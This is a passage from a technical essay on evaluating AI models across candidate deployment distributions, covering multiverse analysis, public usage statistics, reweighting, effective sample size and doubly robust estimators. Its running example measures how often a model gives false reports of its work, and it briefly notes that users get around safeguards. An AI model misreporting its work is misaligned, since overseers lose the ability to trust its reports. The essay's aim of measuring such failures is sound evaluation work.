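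They demonstrate this sorting on simulated data in which inflammation raises depression, with a true effect size of 0.20. Combining every option mechanically produced 1,216 analyses with a median effect of 0.01, which looks like no effect. Sorting the options left two sets of six analyses, which differed in whether they adjusted for fatigue. All six in one set found an effect between 0.14 and 0.16, and all six in the other found roughly zero. Whether to adjust depends on whether fatigue is a cause or a result of depression. The simulated data could not settle that question, but the sorting showed that it was the only one left to answer.

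The same sorting works for deployment. Suppose the company makes a narrower claim, that in consumer chat over the next three months the new model will give false reports of its work in under 1% of replies. On last month's chats the rate is 0.7%. Three other candidates give rates above 1%, each from a sample large enough to rule out chance:

- Chats from the month before give 1.1%. Both months are ordinary and the evaluator has no reason to prefer either, so this is a Type E choice. The result counts against the claim, which held only because of the month the evaluator happened to pick.
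- The company's internal coding tasks give 4%. This is a Type N difference, because the claim was about consumers. The result matters a great deal to the company's engineers but leaves the claim untouched.
- The company will soon add a feature that lets consumers hand over long tasks, on which the model fails 5% of the time. If those tasks grow to 20% of replies, the overall rate will be 0.8 × 0.7% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.6%. Nobody knows how popular the feature will be, so this is a Type U choice.

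For the third case, Del Giudice and Gangestad would advise examining the alternatives separately rather than averaging them. The evaluator would create one candidate set with little use of the feature and another with heavy use, and report both, since dropping the heavy-use set without saying so would hide the main uncertainty. The wording of the claim also matters. If the company had said "under 1% wherever the model is used", the coding tasks would have refuted the claim.

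In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a published dispute that depended on the same distinction. Multiverse analyses in political science had found that results varied greatly with the choice of statistical model. A critic reanalysed them and found that much of the variation came from models that no longer made sense once she had fixed a precise research question. Rohrer and colleagues add that it can be reasonable to include analyses that answer different questions when the purpose is to criticise a vague claim, because they show how much the claim leaves open. If a model is advertised only as "reliable in deployment", an evaluator could fairly test it in all four contexts in the table.

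### Fixing the set before seeing results

An evaluator who has seen the results can find a reason to drop a candidate distribution that gives an unwelcome one. Short and colleagues therefore recommend preregistration, which means publishing a dated record of the planned analyses and the reasons for them before the work begins. Preregistering a single reference distribution would not be enough. Steegen and colleagues observe that preregistering one analysis stops researchers from choosing it to suit the data, but readers still can't tell whether the other reasonable analyses would have agreed.

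Knowledge of past results can also bias the set of candidate distributions. If the company already knows that its models fail often on long coding tasks, it can predict which mixtures will make the new one look good. It would help if someone who has not seen those failure rates chose the set.

A fixed list also keeps technical failures visible. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a preregistered multiverse analysis of text classification methods, reports that one language model failed completely in 36 cases because of unsuitable settings. Published studies rarely mention such failures. If the simulated tools for the workplace assistant kept crashing, that column should stay in the report with no result. An evaluator who discovers a missing context halfway through should add it and note when and why.

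### Objections to candidate sets

A company could test its claim on twelve slightly different weeks of consumer chat and announce that it held under twelve distributions. Short and colleagues warn that similar datasets can create a false impression of robustness in this way. Reporting the share of candidates under which a claim holds makes the problem worse, because adding near-copies of a favorable candidate raises the share. Short and colleagues also caution that how often a result occurs across a multiverse is not the probability that it is true. Requiring a conclusion to hold under every candidate removes the incentive to add near-copies, since they can't offset a failure under the workplace distribution.

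The evaluator can also find near-copies before running the model by comparing the share of each kind of input in two candidates. Two candidates might differ only in that 2% of traffic moves from one kind of input to another. If the model behaves the same on a given kind of input in both, their failure rates can't differ by more than two percentage points. Whether that makes them near-copies depends on the claim. Two points hardly matter when failure rates are around 30%. But if the first candidate's failure rate is 0.01%, and the 2% moves to a kind of input on which the model fails 1% of the time, the rate roughly triples to 0.03%.

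If a conclusion must hold under every candidate distribution, one implausible candidate can defeat a sound claim. A rival could add a distribution in which every consumer asks only about obscure tax law. Poor candidates can also be included by accident. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticise a study of technology use and well-being in adolescents that filled its multiverse, or set of alternative analyses, with more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. One full questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, where 1 means no random error. They estimate that a single item from it would have a reliability of about 0.14, and such noisy measures tend to make a real association look weaker.

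The admissibility test excludes the tax-law distribution because nobody could defend it as the only description of consumer chat. But evaluators could also call a candidate implausible because its results are unfavorable. The best protection is to publish each rejected candidate with the reason for rejecting it and the evidence that would change that decision. For example, a survey finding that many accountants use the app would justify a candidate with far more tax questions, though not one made up entirely of them.

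The developer of a model usually has the best records of how people use it, but also the most to gain from choosing a favourable set of candidate distributions. Lin and colleagues discuss this tension in the case of Waymo, whose own mileage data made a useful safety study possible. They ask for openness about who had access to the data, how the analysts defined their measures and what they assumed, and for independent replication where feasible. They do not conclude that a company's evaluation of itself is invalid.

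Other people can also choose the candidates. In the "many-analysts" approach that Short and colleagues describe, independent experts each propose the one analysis they prefer. A regulator, a business customer and a consumer group could likewise each propose a reference distribution, and the company could then run the tests on data that only it holds. Alternatively, an outsider could copy Steegen and colleagues, who where possible took their options from the original researchers' earlier papers, so that those researchers could hardly call the options unreasonable. An AI company's past safety reports supply such candidates. OpenAI, for example, has used both ChatGPT conversations and internal coding tasks to represent deployment. Rohrer and colleagues think a set tailored to one group's habits suits a critique of that group's work but is a poor basis for answering the underlying question, because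 everyone could share the same blind spot.

People may still disagree about which candidates to test. After the study of adolescents concluded that technology use had only a small association with well-being, a second team ran its own multiverse-style analysis of the same data and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. Jessica Hullman, in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, sees no reason to expect people to agree on a set of analyses more easily than on a single one. She is probably right, but a published set makes the disagreement more specific, because a critic can name the candidate they reject, remove it, and see whether the conclusion changes.

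## Usage records from which candidates can be built

A company can draw candidate distributions directly from its own logs. Regulators, customers and academic researchers have to use statistics that companies publish or conversations that users have agreed to make public. An evaluator can give the text of the public conversations to a new model, which isn't possible with company statistics because they contain only percentages.

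### OpenAI's statistics on consumer ChatGPT

OpenAI Signals is a series of public statistics on how people use ChatGPT. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, draws on a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage for themselves. It leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

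OpenAI's Signals data give the share of messages by topic, country, age group and purpose, and whether each message concerns work. The October release added 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026). Anyone may download and adapt the figures, but they include no message text. According to the report introducing Signals (OpenAI, 2026), automated classifiers label the messages, and OpenAI publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups and adds a little random noise to protect individuals. It also excludes users who have opted out of having their data used for training and those who say they are under 18, so evaluators cannot use Signals to study how a model treats teenagers under 18.

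The series builds on *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which also excluded logged-out users, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Banned users are presumably more likely than others to have misused the product, so the sample is a poor guide to misuse. Chatterji and colleagues picked about 1.1 million conversations at random and then one message from each, so a conversation of 30 messages had the same chance of selection as a conversation of two. Unless their sampling weights correct for length, the shares of messages they report are closer to shares of conversations.

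### Anthropic's Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In the January 2026 report, which used data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) began to separate work, personal and educational use. The March report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), covers 5 to 12 February and samples both Claude.ai, the chat website, and the API, the programming interface developers use to build Claude into their own software.

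Anthropic replaced these one-week samples with continuous sampling for its latest report, which covers spring 2026. It now publishes monthly figures for the API and for "Claude conversations", which combine ordinary chat with Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Anthropic says it last updated the index's dashboard on 26 June 2026, so OpenAI's newest figures are several months more recent.

Anthropic doesn't release transcripts either, but it has let outsiders study them indirectly. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each wrote their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of categories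 and conversations in each study, but an evaluator of misuse would most want to see them.

### Coding, writing, personal and work use

The table below gives the newest figures. For ChatGPT, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports the October shares for work and writing, and *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports the share for coding. The Claude figures come from the March and spring reports. A dash means those reports give no comparable percentage in their main text.

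| | Consumer ChatGPT | Claude.ai | Claude chat and Cowork | Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | To September 2026 | February 2026 | Spring 2026 | February 2026 |
| Unit | Message | Conversation | Conversation | Often a single call within a larger task |
| Work | 32.2% | About 46% | – | – |
| Personal | 67.8%, including all other non-work use | 42% | About 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends | – |
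| Coursework | Not separate | 12% | – | – |
| Writing | 21.4% | – | About a third ("written deliverables") | – |
| Coding | 4.6% ("coding help") | 35% ("computer and mathematical" tasks) | About a sixth ("code and technical work") | – |
| Ten commonest tasks | – | 19% | – | 33% |

The figures for work are the easiest to compare. Subtracting personal use and coursework leaves 46% for work in Anthropic's data, while subtracting the 67.8% of non-work use leaves 32.2% in OpenAI's. Claude.ai users therefore seem to have brought a larger share of work than ChatGPT users did, although the months and units differ. Comparing OpenAI's 67.8% for non-work use with Anthropic's 42% for personal use would exaggerate the difference, because a student's essay counts as coursework in the Claude figures and most likely as non-work in the ChatGPT figures.

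The coding row is much less reliable because its figures rest on different classifications. OpenAI classifies messages by topic. For the 35% figure, Anthropic matched conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves, and people in "computer and mathematical" occupations do more than write code. For the newer figure of about a sixth, Anthropic classified conversations by their main output. If someone asks why a program crashes and Claude explains the fault, the conversation may count as a computer task in the February data and as an "explanation" in the spring data. The fall from 35% to about a sixth therefore doesn't show that coding's share halved.

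Chatterji and colleagues found in 2025 that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while an earlier study of Claude had reported 33%. They attributed the gap partly to different users, and noted that the Claude study counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task. Excluding personal chats raises programming's share of the total even if the amount of programming stays the same.

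The two companies also define writing differently. OpenAI's category includes editing, translating and summarising text the user supplies, and about two thirds of the writing messages in the 2025 study were requests to modify such text. Anthropic's "written deliverables" are finished products such as documents and presentations. An evaluator would have to reclassify one of the datasets before using 21.4% and a third in the same calculation.

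Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a piece of work into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic's classifier labels each call as a separate task. An afternoon of programming can therefore count for far more in the API data than it would as a single conversation on Claude.ai.

Worldwide averages also hide large differences between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its title with OpenAI's paper, classified 20.8% of them as work and 19.6% as coursework. In India, the work share was 18.5%, compared with the 27% Chatterji and colleagues reported worldwide. The Indian sample was young and included many students, which probably explains much of the difference. Language matters too, since more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's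 *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

### How quickly the shares change

Rijo reports that work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT requests in the Signals data. Writing fell from 34% in July 2024 to 21.4%, and practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1%.

On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. Over the same period, coursework fell from 19% to 12% and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, leaving work at about 46% in both months. Anthropic attributes these changes partly to programmers moving from the website to Claude Code, whose traffic appears in the API data. It also cites student holidays in some countries during the February sample and a wave of new sign-ups that brought more casual users. API use became more concentrated, with the ten most common tasks growing from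 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026.

A new feature can also change the mix of uses quickly. OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages about images and other media have since risen to 7.8% of the total. In Brazil and Colombia they make up more than a tenth. Coding's share may be falling, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that Codex is drawing technical work away from the chat product.

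Some swings within a week are larger than these changes between quarters. The share of personal use of Claude differs by nearly 15 percentage points between weekdays and weekends, twice its rise between November and February. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An evaluator who uses a few weekdays of logs to represent a quarter could easily get the share of personal use wrong by several points.

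Joining two series end to end is even riskier. Chatterji and colleagues put work at 47% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 and 27% in June 2025. Adding the latest Signals figure of 32.2% to that series would suggest that work use recovered over the past year. It may have, but the Signals series also starts higher, at 51.6%, so a change of method could also explain the increase. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes a similar discrepancy in information-seeking, which now makes up about a fifth of consumer messages but has grown less in the new data than in earlier data.

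An evaluator needs to know which users are causing a trend before extending it into next quarter. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the shift came from newcomers who used the chatbot differently from the start, while individual users hardly changed their habits.

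Chatterji and colleagues concluded the opposite about ChatGPT, attributing the declining share of work use mainly to changes within each cohort of users rather than to new users. The two studies cover different products and measure different things, so both may be right. If new users drive the change, conversations from people who signed up last month make a sensible candidate distribution for next quarter. If existing users are changing, an evaluator would do better to project the trend within each cohort.

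### Public chat collections

WildChat is the largest public collection considered here. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models through a website in exchange for permission to record and publish the conversations. The latest version, WildChat-4.8M, covers spring 2023 through July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) lists the dataset's fields as the full conversation, the model, the time, the language, moderation labels, the country and state, and a scrambled version of the user's IP address.

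The openly available copy excludes conversations that a moderation system flagged as toxic. Hicke and Tomlinson started from about 3.2 million conversations, which suggests that the filter removes roughly a third of the 4.8 million in the dataset's name. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react when a model refuses a request, used a restricted version that keeps the flagged conversations. An evaluator measuring harassment would also need the restricted version, because the open copy lacks many of the conversations likely to contain it.

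Repeated prompts make up much of WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson called the first 500 characters of a conversation a template if at least 100 conversations shared them. Templated conversations made up 39% of the collection, and the ten most common templates alone made up more than 15%. The largest, with 200,698 conversations or 6.27% of the total, is an instruction for the model to play a character in a group chat for an online game. Others are requests to write descriptions of films in Russian, check whether a text is a job advertisement, or put lists of ingredients into a standard format.

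Most of this looks like software calling the model automatically. Nine of the top ten templates arrived in sudden bursts after September 2024. However, Hicke and Tomlinson counted templates, so their figures don't measure how many people were responsible. A single developer could account for the game character. The second-largest template, used to write prompts for an image generator, may be a text that many users copied from one another.

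A random sample of 10,000 WildChat conversations would contain about 627 copies of the game-character instruction. If a model mishandled that instruction every time, its failure rate would rise by six percentage points for a reason unrelated to ordinary chat. To represent consumers, an evaluator could remove the templates or use only conversations from before September 2024, as Hicke and Tomlinson did for their main analysis. The templated prompts may still be useful in a candidate distribution representing the developer interface, where automatic requests are normal.

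Template traffic may also have distorted conclusions about people. Ma and colleagues analysed 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia and found that self-expression, a category that includes greetings, personal reflection and role play, rose from under 10% in most of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025. They suggest that people were broadening their use of ChatGPT. But the rise coincides with the automated bursts, and the "greetings and chitchat" conversations averaged only 1.05 turns, which would also fit a program sending single messages. Recounting without the templates would help to show which explanation is right.

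Even before the bursts, WildChat differed from a mainstream product. Among its less active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations, creative writing 21.6% and travel 0.6%. Among similar users of Copilot, the shares were 5.1%, 3.5% and 3.2%. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat overrepresents expert users, while Anthropic, comparing it with Claude traffic, describes it as skewed towards casual and creative use. Both descriptions can be correct, because how well WildChat predicts behaviour in real use depends on which product it is meant to represent.

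Comparisons with Signals need similar care. Ma and colleagues classified 61.1% of the Australian conversations as work, against 37.3% in the Signals data they used. They counted academic activity as work, whereas Chatterji and colleagues asked whether a message was for paid work. Some of the gap may come from these different definitions rather than a difference in how Australians use AI.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, is older than WildChat and has fewer fields. It includes conversations with models such as Vicuna and Koala, which date from 2023. Kireyev notes that it contains no user identifier, so an evaluator can weight its conversations equally but not its users. It also doesn't record the sampling settings, which users could adjust to change how much a model's replies varied. WildChat does record those settings, and its scrambled IP addresses identify users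 approximately, since one person may have several addresses and several people may share one.

ShareChat collects conversations that people made public through chatbots' own sharing links. Unlike WildChat, it covers several companies' products, but people choose what to share and are more likely to publish an amusing or impressive exchange than a question about a rash.

### Records of agent sessions

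Companies also publish statistics on coding agents and other systems that carry out long tasks. DoNews' *Anthropic报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news summary and therefore a weak source, describes an Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Modifying code made up 26% of the activity and writing new code 25%. In November, Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions involving research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers were analysing data in 33.7% of the sessions with Claude and in 48.1% of those with Claude Code.

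The same request can produce a very different record in an agent than in a chat. According to Anthropic, half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produce a blog post or article involve 13 or more rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Opus, the more capable class of model, handles 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. An evaluator can't turn chat logs into agent records by changing the share of coding, because session length, the division of labour between user and AI, and the model used all change too.

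### Sources of prompts and sources of shares

WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat supply prompts that an evaluator can run through a new model. Signals and the Economic Index supply only the share of usage in each category, which an evaluator can use to reweight existing results if those results are sorted into the same categories. For example, an evaluator who has failure rates by O*NET task can weight them by Anthropic's O*NET shares, but can't use OpenAI's topic shares unless someone relabels the test items by topic.

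An evaluator can also combine the two kinds of source. Chatterji and colleagues published their classifier instructions, and Ma and colleagues applied that scheme to WildChat. The evaluator could label WildChat prompts the same way, then sample them in the proportions that Signals reports for September 2026. The mix of topics would be current, but the prompts within each topic would still date from 2025 or earlier and come from people who chose to use a free website that recorded what they wrote.

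Anthropic's published studies of agents report shares of usage but include no transcripts that an outside evaluator could sample. The evaluator would have to record new sessions, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did when they collected 20 from researchers working with Claude Code. Each recording would also need to include the files and tools the agent could access, because a new model couldn't attempt the same task without them.

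## Recalculating a result and testing whether the conclusion holds

Testing a conclusion against several candidate distributions takes little more than arithmetic once the evaluator knows how often a model fails on each kind of input. Suppose a company is choosing between two models, A and B, with these failure rates:

| Kind of request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 0.2% | 0.4% |
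| Coding | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Personal advice | 0.5% | 1.0% |

It has three candidate distributions, which differ in how common each kind of request is:

| Context | Everyday | Coding | Advice | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.335% | 0.52% |
| Developer use | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1.31% | 0.82% |
| Workplace use | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.695% | 0.64% |

A's rate in consumer chat, for example, is 0.80 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 2.0% + 0.15 × 0.5% = 0.335%.

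The claim that A is safer than B holds in consumer chat but not in the other two contexts. A does worse than B only on coding requests, which make up 5% of consumer requests but 60% of developer requests. The claim that both models fail in under 1.5% of responses holds in all three contexts, because the highest of the six failure rates is 1.31%. Both conclusions assume the failure rates are exact, but real rates are estimated from samples, and sampling error can leave either conclusion in doubt.

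### Reweighting one sample to represent another context

Suppose the company has graded one response from each of 10,000 consumer conversations and has graded nothing from developer use. It can still estimate the developer rate by *reweighting*, which means recalculating the average so that each kind of case counts as often as it occurs in the other distribution. If kind k makes up a share qₖ of the sample and pₖ of the target, each response of that kind gets the weight

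wₖ = pₖ / qₖ

and the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if response i failed and 0 if it did not. The weights here are 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for everyday questions, 0.60/0.05 = 12 for coding and 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 for advice. Each graded coding response therefore stands for twelve.

Real inputs seldom fall neatly into three kinds, so an evaluator can instead train a classifier to distinguish consumer conversations from developer ones and convert its predicted probabilities into weights. Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures*, use this method with logistic regression to apply medical trial results to other groups of patients.

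Reweighting gives the right answer only under two conditions. One is *overlap*, which means that every kind of case in the target must also occur in the sample. If nobody in the consumer sample had asked about code, the coding weight would be 0.60 divided by zero. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) explain that data from an emergency department can't reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which reweights existing benchmarks to predict a language model's score on new prompts, treats extreme weights as a sign that overlap has failed and recommends adding more varied source data.

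The other condition is that a given kind of case is equally likely to cause a failure in both settings, so that a coding question from a consumer causes failures as often as one from a developer. This is harder to check because the evaluator has no graded developer responses to compare. The condition may not hold, since models sometimes answer the same question differently in a different setting. Consumers may also ask easier coding questions than developers do, in which case "coding" is too broad a category.

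Evidence from social science suggests that the condition often fails. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, giving 680 studies at 65 sites. They predicted the result at one site from the result at another, adjusting for recorded traits such as age, gender, education, income and political views. The prediction intervals still missed the true result too often, even though the laboratories were trying to run identical experiments.

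Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, found a similar problem with GPT-4.1. They used its results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to estimate its performance on two altered versions. One changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic of the problems. A standard adjustment overestimated performance on both, by more where the logic had changed. The original problems were probably in GPT-4.1's training data, and the adjustment couldn't account for that.

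Reweighting also can't repair a badly chosen sample of graded responses. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint or a flag, and simulates this by selecting responses that users rejected about twice as often as other responses. If model A's failures were twice as likely to be graded, its consumer rate would appear to be 0.67% rather than 0.335%, and reweighting to developer use would give about 2.6% rather than 1.31%. *Beyond the Training Distribution* handles selective grading by also dividing each weight by the estimated probability that the case was graded. That works if recorded features explain which cases were graded, which the grades alone can't confirm, whereas grading a random sample avoids the problem.

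### Effective sample size

Even when both conditions hold, reweighting costs precision. Suppose each yᵢ has the same variance σ² and the weights are fixed. The variance of the weighted average is then σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². An ordinary average of m cases has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of unweighted cases that would be equally informative:

m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

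The consumer sample contains 8,000 everyday questions, 500 coding questions and 1,500 requests for advice. The weights add up to 3,000 + 6,000 + 1,000 = 10,000. Their squares add up to 1,125 + 72,000 + 667 = 73,792. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000² / 73,792, or about 1,355. Nearly all the reduction in effective sample size comes from the coding questions, because they make up 5% of the sample but carry 60% of the total weight.

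Reducing the sample from 10,000 to an effective size of 1,355, or 13.6%, is severe. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which reweights test items to compare language models fairly, calculated the same ratio for 120 comparisons. The median was 90% and the lowest was 14.4%. The paper treats anything below 50% as a warning.

The formula is also only a rough guide. The documentation of *balance* (2023), a software package for correcting biased samples, notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, object that the formula does not account for which quantity the evaluator is averaging, so the same weights can be adequate for one quantity and very poor for another. The formula is particularly misleading for rare events.

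Both problems occur in the example, where A's failures are concentrated in coding, the kind with the largest weight. The 500 coding responses contain only about ten failures, which almost entirely determine the estimate for developer use. Calculating the variance from the actual failure rates gives a standard error of about 0.38 percentage points. A new sample of about 910 developer conversations would give the same standard error, so the formula's figure of 1,355 was too high.

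Weights from a classifier can also cause problems because a few may be very large. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to the largest weights to measure how extreme they are, and finds that the usual effective sample size becomes highly unreliable when the distribution of weights has too heavy a tail.

A high effective sample size does not establish overlap either. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested several ways of comparing language model configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers. One method reweighted a baseline configuration's responses to represent what another configuration would write. After the weights were smoothed, the effective sample size was above 80% of the sample, but the method picked the better of two configurations only 47% of the time, about what chance would give. The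 baseline had hardly ever written the kind of response that the others typically would. This experiment shifted the responses rather than the mix of topics, but the same problem can occur with topics. If many developer requests came with attached code files and no consumer request did, the effective sample size would still be 1,355, because the three categories don't record attachments.

### When to collect new data

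Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to decide whether reweighting is enough. In one example, a model that predicts employment is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They divide the drop in accuracy among three causes: hard cases that also occur in West Virginia are more common in Maryland, similar people have different outcomes in the two states, and some kinds of people in Maryland are rare or absent in the training data. Reweighting can deal with the first cause, but the other two may require new data from Maryland.

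The split needs only a modest number of graded cases from the target. Suppose the company grades a small sample of developer responses and finds that A fails on 1.9% of them, whereas reweighting predicted 1.31%. The observed rate is 1.565 percentage points above the consumer rate of 0.335%. The different mix of requests accounts for 0.975 points, and the remaining 0.59 must come from different behaviour within the three kinds of request, unless it is sampling error. The company should then collect more developer conversations or look for finer categories that remove the discrepancy.

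Evaluators also need new data when the weights are too uneven, but not necessarily a whole new sample. If results on coding questions don't depend on their source, adding 4,500 coding questions from anywhere would make the developer estimates almost as precise as 10,000 new developer conversations would.

### Deployment-weighted and doubly robust estimators

Grading is usually the expensive part of an evaluation because careful grades may require an expert. An automated grader can score every response cheaply, but it makes errors. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a *deployment-weighted* score. The method starts with the reweighted average of the expert grades, then compares the reweighted average of the automated scores on the expert-graded subset with their reweighted average on the full set. If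 the subset's average is lower, which suggests that its items happen to be harder, the method raises the expert average. It tolerates bias in the automated scores because it uses them only to reduce noise. The paper reports measured gains on eight benchmarks for a related estimate of performance on each kind of item. It derives the deployment-weighted version mathematically but does not test it.

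That method still depends on correct weights. A *doubly robust* estimator adds some insurance. It uses a model m(x) that predicts the chance of failure on input x, and calculates

average of m(x) over the target inputs + average of w(x) × (y − m(x)) over the graded sample

The added term corrects the predictions using their errors on graded cases. Suppose the prediction model is right about everyday questions and advice but puts A's failure rate on coding at 1.5% instead of 2.0%. The average prediction over developer inputs is then 1.01%. On graded consumer coding questions, the failure rate is 0.5 points higher than predicted. Weighting that error by coding's 60% share adds 0.3 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 1.31%. If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the errors average out to zero within each kind of input, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

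*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applies doubly robust estimation to human ratings of AI systems, where the people who rate responses may differ from the people who will use the product. To improve the predictions, a language model rates responses as a person with given characteristics would. The estimate is valid if either the prediction model or the weights are good enough. The method still assumes that the same kind of rater gives the same ratings to the same kind of content in both populations, so it doesn't protect against changes in how people rate.

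Reusing old responses isn't always worth the trouble, either. An evaluator who has the developer prompts can run both models on them. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated automated grader ranked pairs of configurations correctly 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the best approach that also used the old responses. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting a small set of trusted grades in every new context to check whether the automated grader is still right on average. If it isn't, the evaluator should recalibrate it or decline to state a failure rate. In their test, this check revealed that the grader had overrated a deliberately unhelpful configuration, although the "trusted" grades came from GPT-5 rather than from people.

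### Why a conclusion can extend to mixtures

The company will probably serve all three contexts at once, in proportions it can't predict. It doesn't have to test every possible proportion. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the candidates, and let M be a mixture in which candidate j has share λⱼ, with the shares adding up to 1. If dⱼₖ is the share of kind k in candidate j, then

R(M) = Σₖ (Σⱼ λⱼ dⱼₖ) rₖ = Σⱼ λⱼ (Σₖ dⱼₖ rₖ) = Σⱼ λⱼ R(Dⱼ)

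The failure rate on the mixture is the average of the candidates' failure rates, weighted by their shares. Mathematically, an average is *linear* in the distribution.

If every R(Dⱼ) is below a threshold t, their weighted average is below t too. Both models fail in under 1.5% of responses in each of the three contexts, so they also do under every mixture of them. The same argument applies to the difference between the two models' failure rates, which determines their ranking. B is safer in both developer and workplace use, so it is safer in any combination of the two. The argument doesn't generally settle which model is safer in combinations that include consumer chat, because A is safer there.

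Mixing contexts requires weaker assumptions than reweighting. It is valid even if a model behaves quite differently on coding questions in different contexts, as long as its overall rate in each context was measured there and stays the same when that context's share of use changes.

The guarantee covers only mixtures of the candidates. A new coding product with 90% coding requests and 10% everyday questions is not such a mixture, and A would fail on 1.82% of its requests. Mixing the candidates also cannot add a context that is missing from all of them.

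Some statistics, unlike an average, can be higher for a mixture of uses than for any single use. Suppose a company claims that the length of its model's answers varies little. In consumer chat the answers average 100 words with a standard deviation of 50, and in developer use they average 900 words with the same standard deviation. In an even mixture of the two, the standard deviation is about 403 words, because the variance also reflects the distance between the two averages.

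Correlations can even change sign, an effect known as *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose both models are already in use, but 90% of A's traffic comes from the workplace and 10% from developers, while B's traffic is the reverse. Being answered by B is then associated with fewer failures in each context but more in the pooled logs, where A fails on 0.9 × 0.695% + 0.1 × 1.31% = 0.76% of requests and B on 0.1 × 0.64% + 0.9 × 0.82% = 0.80%. This doesn't contradict the linearity argument, which requires the same mixture for both models.

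Odds ratios, which are common in medical research, can be lower in a mixture of contexts than in any of the contexts alone. Boughdiri and colleagues class them as "non-collapsible", unlike differences and ratios of rates. For example, if one model fails 10% of the time in one context and 90% in another, and a second model's odds of failure are nine times as high in each, the second model fails 50% and 98.8% of the time. In an even mixture of the two contexts, the first model fails 50% of the time and the second 74.4%, so the odds ratio is only 2.9. A claim that the second model's odds of failure are at least five times as high would be true in both contexts but false in the mixture.

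In rankings based on votes, a model that wins most comparisons under every candidate distribution also wins most under any mixture of them, because its share of wins is an average. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that the model that wins more comparisons can have the lower average value to users. It might be slightly better on most tasks and far worse on the rest, and a single vote doesn't record how much better an answer was. The paper also proves that recovering the ranking by average value can require repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task, which public voting sites rarely collect.

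### The tipping share

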